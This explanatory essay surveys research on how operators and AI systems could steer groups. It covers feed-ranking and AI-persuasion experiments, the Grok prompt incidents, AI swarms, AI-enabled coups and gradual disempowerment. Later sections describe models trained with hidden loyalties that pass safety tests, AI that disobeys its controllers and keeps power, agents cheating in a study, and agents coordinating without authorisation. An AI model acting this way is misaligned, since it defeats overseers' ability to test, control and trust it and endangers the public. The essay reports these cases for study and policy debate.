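Stewart and colleagues then added bots that always supported one party. Six well-placed bots raised the favoured party's average vote to 53%, but the party did not win significantly more often. In these games, changing who saw whom was at least as effective as adding bots.

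Everyone did worse when both sides steered the group. When both parties mostly saw their own members, only 15% of games produced a winner, compared with 55% in the basic version, and none did when both parties had bots. The operator of a real platform might prefer deadlock, because it leaves existing arrangements in place.

The experiment lasted four minutes and used invented parties, so it is weak evidence of how easily people change their minds on issues they care about. In computer simulations based on the players' behaviour, the effects were larger in bigger networks, where even a party half the size of its rival could win a majority. Stewart and colleagues also found influence gaps in online political discussions and in six of the eight European legislative chambers they examined. Those gaps show that lopsided networks exist, but not that they changed any votes.

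### When can members resist?

Members can resist if they notice what the operator is doing, but they often see too little to notice. A purple player whose poll shows six purple supporters can't tell that yellow leads in most of the other polls. If the players could meet and compare polls, they would quickly discover the pattern. Conversation outside the platform is most useful for such comparisons. It would also help members of a conversational swarm learn which of their points had reached other rooms.

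Members can also give the hub less weight. If they reduce w from 0.2 to 0.05 while h stays at 0.8, the hub's influence falls from a half to a fifth. If the hub never listens, the same change only slows the others' movement toward its estimate. In the example where the hub starts at 120, the others' average would reach 108 after ten rounds instead of 117.9. That difference could still change the result if the group votes after ten rounds, so a stubborn hub benefits from a long discussion, which gives its opponents a reason to want an early vote.

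Leaving is the simplest response for a volunteer, but it can increase the hub's influence over those who stay. The people who trust the hub least are likely to leave first, and the remaining members give it more weight on average. An employee whose company uses the platform to make decisions may be unable to leave without losing their job, and someone who merely stops taking part will still have to live with what the others decide.

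## Has steering of this kind been shown in real populations?

Researchers have tested ranking on real users more than any other control point. A social media feed has to rank posts, and a browser extension lets researchers change the order on volunteers' screens without the platform's help. These experiments show that ranking can shift political feelings and opinions, usually slightly. Other studies show that AI can change people's minds in conversation or while helping them write, though mostly in tests with paid participants. None of this research shows an operator changing the result of an election.

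### Can reordering a feed change what people think?

The first large experiments did not show steering of this kind. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta let academics alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users, and the first results came out in 2023. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, and Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarisation, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread. For three months, Guess and colleagues also gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

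Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, sorted posts by content instead of author. Their browser extension sent each volunteer's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or undemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features far down the feed. In the other, it added more such posts. The study had 1,256 American participants, including comparison groups whose feeds stayed the same.

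After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to four or five degrees. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the change lasted. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and people rarely resist a change they haven't noticed.

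A much longer experiment did not produce a bigger effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value, which is a form of bridging. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or well-being.

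The extension couldn't change what people saw in phone apps, so a platform that adopted these rankings everywhere might have more influence. Stray and colleagues surveyed people while the new rankings were still running, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last after the rankings stopped.

### Why might switching an algorithm off change nothing?

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching X's own algorithm on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, so some users switched feeds in each direction and others kept the one they had.

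| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of top policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
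| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on current issues to the right, mainly among Republicans and independents. Turning it off did not move opinions back, and people who turned it off ended up with views much like those of people who kept it on. Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

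Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, while liberal posts appeared only 3% more often. Some people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. Facebook's users had used its algorithmic feed for years before Guess and colleagues switched it off, so they may likewise have kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to.

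This explanation is uncertain because people had chosen their original feed, and random assignment only makes a fair comparison between people who started on the same one. Those who had sought out the chronological feed may react more strongly to new content. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but the two groups could still differ in traits they didn't measure, such as personality.

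Other differences between the studies could have contributed. The Meta experiments changed the sources, the reshares or the order of posts, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. A like-minded source may post mostly recipes, so seeing less of it would not necessarily reduce exposure to political anger. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people who saw little political content, and about a third of the posts their participants viewed were political.

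Another problem, raised in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), is that users affect each other's feeds. Someone on a chronological Facebook feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. An experiment that changes a small part of the network may therefore miss the effects of changing everyone's feed at once.

None of this shows that X meant to favour conservatives. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. An algorithm that promotes whatever attracts the most likes and comments could produce such a tilt by accident. But if such a tilt can shift opinions, an owner who wanted to shift them could presumably create one.

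### How well does AI persuade people?

An operator could have an AI argue with people directly, instead of choosing which human arguments they see. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested how well this works. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

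The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points.

Most of this advantage seems to come from how much the models can write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also reduced the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

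Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). These are correlations between group averages, so they can't prove that the claims changed people's minds. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. If that holds elsewhere, an operator can't rely on the audience to distrust an AI that argues fluently but gets its facts wrong.

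The effects mostly faded within months. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

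These results are about persuading people who are already listening. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss an assigned issue with a stranger, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which voters also changed their views after talking to AI. Outside a study, though, people also hear from friends and rival campaigns, and they can ignore the message, so a party that bought the most persuasive AI available would still have to get people to talk to it.

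That obstacle is smaller in the systems proposed for collective intelligence. Someone whose employer holds discussions on Thinkscape already talks with an AI agent there, perhaps every month. Repeated conversations could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people could learn to discount the agent. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

### Can a writing assistant change its user's mind?

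Writing assistants easily get their users' attention, because the users have asked for help. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant appeared in both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

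*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by some of the same researchers, published in Science Advances. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

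About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Because this group was self-selected, it may have differed from the comparison group from the start. The second experiment addressed this kind of problem by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about topics such as fracking or the death penalty. Opinions moved towards the slant among people who got slanted suggestions and didn't move among those who got none.

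Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning users about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

The researchers asked for people's opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift might have disappeared within days. They also built the slant in deliberately, and the experiments don't show how often commercial assistants have one or how much it matters when someone is writing an ordinary email. Even so, writing with an assistant is closer to how people use AI every day than debating a stranger is. A person in a debate can tell that the other side wants to change their mind, whereas these users believed they were only getting help with their own arguments.

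### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions?

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a user who had asked about a baseball player's statistics.

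xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had got around its review process, and it promised additional checks. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

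This was the second such case that year. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too (The Decoder, 2025). After the May incident, the company published Grok's prompts on GitHub.

In July, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. xAI later apologized and said that an update active for 16 hours had made Grok too likely to echo X users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI presumably did not want this result, so control over Grok's instructions did not give it full control over Grok's answers.

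The three cases show that a few sentences can change what a chatbot tells people across a whole platform, and that an employee may be able to insert them without approval. They don't show that Grok changed anyone's opinions, and the May and July changes were so crude that users noticed them almost at once. The slanted writing assistants measurably shifted opinions, and hardly any user noticed. An operator who wanted to steer people would have good reason to imitate the assistants rather than Grok.

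### Could an outsider fake a crowd?

People who don't run a platform can also steer its members by joining under many names. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI will make this much easier. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and pursue a shared goal with little human oversight. The accounts vary what they write and adapt to people's replies. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same thing at the same time.

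A crowd's judgment is informative when its members judge independently, and a swarm reduces that independence. Suppose 30 accounts on a town's platform oppose closing a street, and one lobbyist runs them all. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so together they provide only as much information as one independent judge, but a resident who reads their posts will probably think that 30 neighbours object. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to fake agreement between opposing camps. That would make bridging systems such as Community Notes an obvious target, since they use such agreement as a sign of quality.

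Much of the article is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional. They expect swarms to join vulnerable communities, run huge numbers of small experiments to find out which messages work, and gradually change what people consider normal. The activity they report as already happening is more limited. Deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from them.

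In the best-measured case that Schroeder and colleagues cite, researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run fake Twitter accounts in 2016, but just 1% of users saw 70% of the material. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour made the operation expensive and slow, and that AI would remove both limits. This is plausible, but cheaper posts don't automatically reach more people. In voting games that Stewart and colleagues ran, adding six well-placed bots did not help a party win significantly more often.

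AI accounts that hold real conversations might influence people more than accounts that only post. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with voters. But the persuasion experiments measured the effect of such conversations only on participants who had agreed to talk.

### Do behavioural data make societies wiser or easier to control?

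Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks that data about people's behaviour can help societies make better decisions. In *Social Physics* (2014), he describes using phones and wearable badges to record who interacts with whom, and argues that groups do better when they get ideas from many varied sources. On eToro, a website where people can copy one another's trades, he found that traders who learned from a diverse group earned more than those who traded alone or copied within a closed circle. Pentland proposes using such data to adjust the connections within a group, for instance by giving isolated members small incentives to look at other people's ideas. To prevent abuse, he wants people to own the data about themselves and control who uses it.

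Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, sees the same methods as a source of power over people. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she criticises Pentland's work at length and argues that companies collect far more data than they need to run their services, and use it to sell predictions of what people will do. A prediction is most reliable when the company can help make it come true, so companies have a reason to shape behaviour as well as record it. In her view, whoever holds the data will tune the group for their own benefit.

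The ranking experiments give Pentland modest support. Stray and colleagues' new rankings made people slightly less hostile to their opponents, and X users spent slightly more time on the site, so a company might not lose business by adopting such rankings. But people didn't become better informed, and the study didn't ask any group to make a decision, so it is weak evidence that societies would become wiser. Several of the rankings used language models to judge the content of posts, which doesn't require a record of each user's behaviour. The eToro result fits Pentland's theory better, although skilled traders may simply be better at choosing whom to learn from.

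Zuboff's strongest support comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm favours posts that attract likes and comments, and that exposure to it kept people on the site and shifted their political opinions. It did not change their party loyalty, which suggests that this power has limits. The evidence that this power depends on detailed knowledge of each person is weaker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, found only small gains from personalisation. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could supply. An operator may therefore gain more from deciding what everyone sees than from knowing each person well.

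Pentland and Zuboff could both cite the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. A single browser extension made people warmer or colder towards the other party by about the same amount, depending on which posts the researchers set it to move. Pentland's data rights would not determine who makes that choice, because a person who withdrew all their data would still see whatever the operator put at the top of the feed.

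## Could a few people gain lasting control, or could everyone lose it?

An operator who steers people through their feeds still depends on those people, who can refuse to work, pay or fight for a plan they dislike. The ranking experiments suggest that a feed usually changes people's minds only slightly. Some researchers fear that AI agents will make such refusals ineffective, so that whoever controls enough agents could ignore public opinion instead of having to change it.

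Others fear that nobody will be in control. Companies, governments and networks of agents could gradually stop responding to people, including those who officially run them. Both fears concern systems that mostly don't exist yet, so the case for each rests more on reasoning and history than on experiments.

### Why refusal has restrained rulers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the first fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. There is a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from an organisation that gives career advice. It has three premises and a conclusion:

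1. To seize and keep power, rulers have needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI agents could do these people's jobs.
3. The agents would obey whoever controlled them.
4. Therefore, people could no longer restrain a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 officers, the chance is less than 1%. If the plotters instead use 500 copies of one AI model, the copies will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that none of them reports the plot could be close to 99%. This is another form of correlated error, because the 500 copies provide little more than one independent chance of refusal. The correlation can also work against the plotters, who lose all 500 workers at once if the model reliably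 refuses to help with coups.

The first premise is true if "many" means enough people, but not if it means most. Dictators have often ruled populations that wanted to remove them. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup by persuading other forces not to intervene, so a plotter in a fragile state may not need AI.

But mature democracies almost never have coups, and running a modern country takes far more people than capturing a palace. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Agents would therefore make the biggest difference in countries with strong institutions, where a plotter today can't find enough willing helpers.

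### Could agents replace soldiers and officials?

Forecasts of full automation seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers in one survey gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2116. An AI that could do every task should be able to do nearly every job, yet the two dates are almost 70 years apart.

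A ruler wouldn't need agents that could do everything. Agents that handled paperwork, planning and surveillance could replace many officials, though not the people who guard prisons or repair power lines. Even AI research, which developers have the most reason to automate, depends on people. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. But no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

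The agents also need people. A data centre runs on electricity, cooling and spare parts, so its technicians could stop the agents by walking out. This would limit a ruler until there were enough robots that could do the repairs.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and thirteen colleagues insist that even an artificial superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It might not be able to cure ageing or build machines atom by atom, according to a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. Such limits would not necessarily prevent a takeover, because a ruler only has to be stronger than the people who might resist.

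The second premise matters most for armed force. 80,000 Hours describes a coup in which someone gains control of military AI systems, perhaps after a government has deployed them too quickly because of competition with another country. Many people working in offices might still object, but they would have no soldiers to ask for help.

### Whom would the agents obey?

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three situations. Institutions could make their AI systems loyal to one leader, someone could give the systems a hidden loyalty, or a small group could have the most powerful systems to itself. The first requires no deception. If a government trains military systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, the head of state can order them to carry out a coup.

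A hidden loyalty would work more like a network of spies. Someone inside an AI company would alter a model's training so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person when an opportunity arose. The company would then unknowingly supply copies to businesses, ministries and armed forces. Every copy would have the same loyalty, so there would be no need to recruit each one separately, as a spy agency must do with its agents.

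A hidden loyalty might also spread to later models. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems doing research inside laboratories already have an insider's access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such a system could subtly influence the models it helps to build. 80,000 Hours says that hidden loyalties may become possible, not that they have already occurred.

A hidden loyalty would have to survive safety tests and later training, and take effect at the right moment. The person who planted it could hardly rehearse the coup, because every rehearsal would risk exposure. Altering the model might also have unintended effects, as xAI's July change to Grok's instructions did, though a more skilled attempt might be much harder to notice.

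The agents might also disobey. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a page on the forum LessWrong about the report, argues that anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with the job and can't easily have other people supervise it. An AI with its own goals could then very easily keep power. 80,000 Hours thinks this danger could deter some plotters. A reckless plotter might go ahead anyway, and the public would lose control whether the plotter or the AI ended up in charge.

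More obedient AI would reduce the danger from disobedient systems, but it would also make the third premise more likely to be true. The risk depends on whose instructions the systems follow when their controller asks for something illegal.

### Could rivals stop them?

The conclusion doesn't follow if other groups have powerful agents too. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best models. If that gap lasts, the first group to have a dangerous capability has about four months before many others get it. That is long enough for a coup but probably too short to take over the world economy.

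The gap could become more important if AI started to speed up its own development. If the leading company's research became ten times as fast while everyone else's stayed the same, it would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in 40. 80,000 Hours regards such a runaway lead as one of the main routes to extreme concentration of power, but accepts that the acceleration might never happen or might not last long.

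Rivals can catch up partly by training their own models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to do this. Continued distillation would make it harder for American officials to preserve their country's lead, but it would also make a monopoly harder to maintain. However, rivals who copied a model with a hidden loyalty might copy the loyalty too, which would make them less independent than they seemed.

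Anyone who copies a model also needs chips to run it, so open-weight models spread skill much more evenly than power. If a company runs a million agents and a group of citizens can afford chips for a thousand, the company has a thousand times as many workers, even if both use the same model.

A slower route to control is to become richer than the rest of the world combined. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. If a leader's income grows at rate g and everyone else's at rate r, the time it takes to go from a share s to a share S of the total is:

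years = ln[(S/(1 − S)) / (s/(1 − s))] / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + r)]

The table shows how long it would take to reach 99% if everyone else's income grew by 3% a year.

| Starting share | Leader grows by 10% a year | Leader doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, like the largest economy | 87 years | 9 years |
| 1%, larger than any company today | 140 years | 14 years |

With growth of 10% a year, rivals would have decades to copy the technology, impose trade restrictions or change the law. The route is dangerous only if AI makes growth much faster than in any large economy so far and the leader can keep others from sharing in that growth.

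### Laws and divisions among the rulers

Laws could also prevent such a lead from turning into political control. A company owns its data centres only as long as courts and police uphold its claim, and a government could tax the company or break it up. 80,000 Hours accepts that the ordinary response of regulators, voters and the media might be enough. But officials could lose the ability to enforce the law if they came to depend on the company's AI for information or protection.

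In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a council overseeing all American AI development. Apex can't outvote the other members, but its AI systems also advise the council. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council produces economic models that predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex can get its way without breaking the law because everyone else bases their decisions on its advice.

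The scenario also shows how a ruling group might split. The other six members have good reason to fear Apex, and could demand advisers from a rival company or ask the public for support. In the past, a losing faction could look for allies among soldiers, workers or voters, and often had to offer them something in return. If agents did the fighting and the work, the factions would compete for chips and passwords instead. A split would then protect the public only if one side still needed people's help. The person who controlled the agents might also remove all the others.

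To last, a regime would have to survive these divisions for much longer than it took to seize power. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why it could. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve little. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Ruling the world would require control of AI systems, chips and armed force everywhere. 80,000 Hours concedes that a group that seized one institution could still be far from making all the important decisions about the future. A temporary seizure of one country is therefore much more plausible than permanent rule by a few people over everyone.

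### Could the world need a single decision-maker?

Bostrom, who set a high standard for what counts as collective superintelligence, has also given a reason to want some central power. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI.

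A singleton could solve problems that independent powers can't. Suppose two companies would both prefer to test their new AI systems for six months, but each fears that the other will release first. If they can't trust or check each other, both may skip the tests. An authority above them could require both to wait, which would leave both better off by their own standards.

Central power could also limit access to dangerous technology. If 100 groups could each start a deadly pandemic, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The same arithmetic makes a coup hard to hide among the 100 officers. Spreading power helps when it lets more people stop a harmful plan, but not when it lets more people carry one out alone.

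80,000 Hours accepts that a monopoly on AI could reduce such misuse, the pressure to cut corners on safety, and the risk of war between great powers, but points out that regulation and international agreements might do the same without a dictatorship. Bostrom's argument doesn't support rule by a small group either, since citizens could elect a world authority and restrict it to a few dangerous technologies.

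Trying to create a single power could itself be dangerous. Countries that believe second place means permanent defeat may take desperate risks, even if that belief is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND warn about a race driven by the belief that a lasting and overwhelming advantage will go to the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work people do. They advise the United States to make itself more resilient to a rival's AI instead of putting victory above everything else.

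Whoever wins control might also rule badly, since people willing to seize power may have other bad traits. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in the 1970s. Even a well-meaning ruler could make a moral mistake permanent, as the Victorians would have done if they had been able to lock in their values.

However, a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor critics or torture dissidents, and might be rich enough to give everyone a comfortable life. The same security would also leave people entirely dependent on the ruler's goodwill, because it would remove the pressure to keep them well off. John Stewart's warlord felt that pressure only because he had rivals.

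Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, argues against any single authority, whether a government, a cautious laboratory or a well-behaved AI. The post says the risks are real, but that governments have used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as the United States did while hunting Soviet spies in the 1950s. It also argues that a centralised project is unlikely to give way later to a decentralised future. The argument is strong against giving one body general authority, but weaker against shared control over something as specific as pandemic weapons.

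### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment" in a paper of that name. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests, even if every AI system does what its user asks.

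Suppose a government spends £1 billion on training that raises wages by £4 billion. If it taxes wages at 30%, it gets back £1.2 billion, so the training pays for itself even if ministers care only about the budget. Now suppose AI does most of the work and the same training raises wages by only £1 billion. The government gets back £300 million and is £700 million worse off. The training may still improve people's lives, but ministers have lost a selfish reason to provide it.

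The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that use more AI might grow faster and pay a larger share of taxes, which would give them more influence over the law. They could then lobby for rules that let AI replace more people. A manager who resisted would risk losing business to a competitor. Even the people at the top might therefore feel they had no choice, which is the biggest difference from a coup, where somebody gets what they want.

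People without economic power would still have votes. Governments already pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. Norway remains democratic despite its government's large income from oil and gas, though several other oil-producing states have used such income to rule without consent. Economic usefulness is therefore not all that keeps governments responsive. But neither example shows what would happen in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed, including the work of the police who protect ballot boxes.

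Another reply, from Windows on Theory, is that an economy is ultimately about what people value, so markets won't necessarily push people to hand over control. People might keep paying for human teachers or musicians because they want a person to do the job. This would preserve some work and income, but it would not by itself give anyone influence over a central bank or an army.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure any loss of control. Evidence for their argument would include a long fall in the share of taxes that comes from people's work, followed by governments paying less attention to what voters want. Automation would not be enough if governments still paid as much attention to voters. The process would also have to become hard to reverse, because people who can still vote to take back control have not lost it.

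### How a general intelligence could arise from a network

A collective of agents could also become powerful without anyone building it as one system. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general intelligence might first arise in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this hypothesis "Patchwork AGI".

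Suppose an investor wants a report on a company. One agent finds the accounts, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth checks the result. None could write the report alone. If this network of agents can also find new specialists for legal, medical and engineering problems, it may eventually handle almost any intellectual task.

*Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises two reasons why AGI might emerge from a group of agents. Agents can divide a problem and check one another's work, and a set of specialists may cost less than one general model. New communication standards also let agents find tools and send requests to one another automatically. According to the article, the researchers concede that there is no convincing evidence of such a system yet and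 that AGI could still arrive as a single model.

Testing each agent separately might not reveal what the network could do. Tomašev and his co-authors cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. A regulator who inspected one program would find no agreement to raise prices. In a larger network, responsibility for harm could be spread over so many agents and owners that nobody could say who had caused it.

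They propose watching for sudden jumps in the network's ability to solve problems, especially when some agents are also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. The agents involved might form a tightly connected cluster. The researchers say existing methods for finding such clusters in human social networks may need extending, because agents can copy themselves, create assistants or disappear.

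Some evidence suggests that agents can organise themselves in unexpected ways. In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some began to cheat, and the group developed specialised roles. Outside controlled studies, the agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, coordinated through message boards without authorisation. Clark worries that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop goals their developers didn't intend.

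Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but argues that software doesn't need to be autonomous, let alone conscious, to do terrible damage. The second point matters more for Patchwork AGI, since a network could escape people's control simply because each agent follows instructions that make sense locally. However, neither the mathematical study nor the attack is evidence of a network with general intelligence.

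Other researchers connected with Google have made similar predictions. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. *From AGI to ASI* extends the idea to superintelligence and suggests that a network's ability may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact. But it also cautions that human organisations benefit from members with different specialities, and that nobody knows how much a group of nearly identical language models can gain from working together.

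Tomašev and his co-authors argue that a network might nevertheless be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because outsiders can observe messages and transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This assumes that the agents operate in a market designed for oversight, which keeps records of what they do. The advantage is smaller if they communicate over the open internet and leave no such records.

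Governing the network would also create a new point of control, because somebody would have to run the system that identifies agents and can stop them. The researchers warn that powerful people, or the network itself, could capture this system. A government that built the system to prevent everyone from losing control could therefore help a few people gain control, unless it also limited the power of whoever ran it.

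### Does a distributed superintelligence already exist?

In *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* (2026), RAND goes much further and claims that a distributed superintelligence already exists. It argues that millions of models and agents are spreading faster than governments can track, and that together they can do things no single model can. It also stresses that machines have advantages over people, such as speed, memory and ease of copying, which can make even ordinary intelligence powerful.

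The claim depends on a weak definition of superintelligence. A calculator and a map can together do things that neither can do alone, and markets and scientific communities have long done things that no individual could. Bostrom's definition is far more demanding, and researchers would need several kinds of evidence to show that today's agents meet it.

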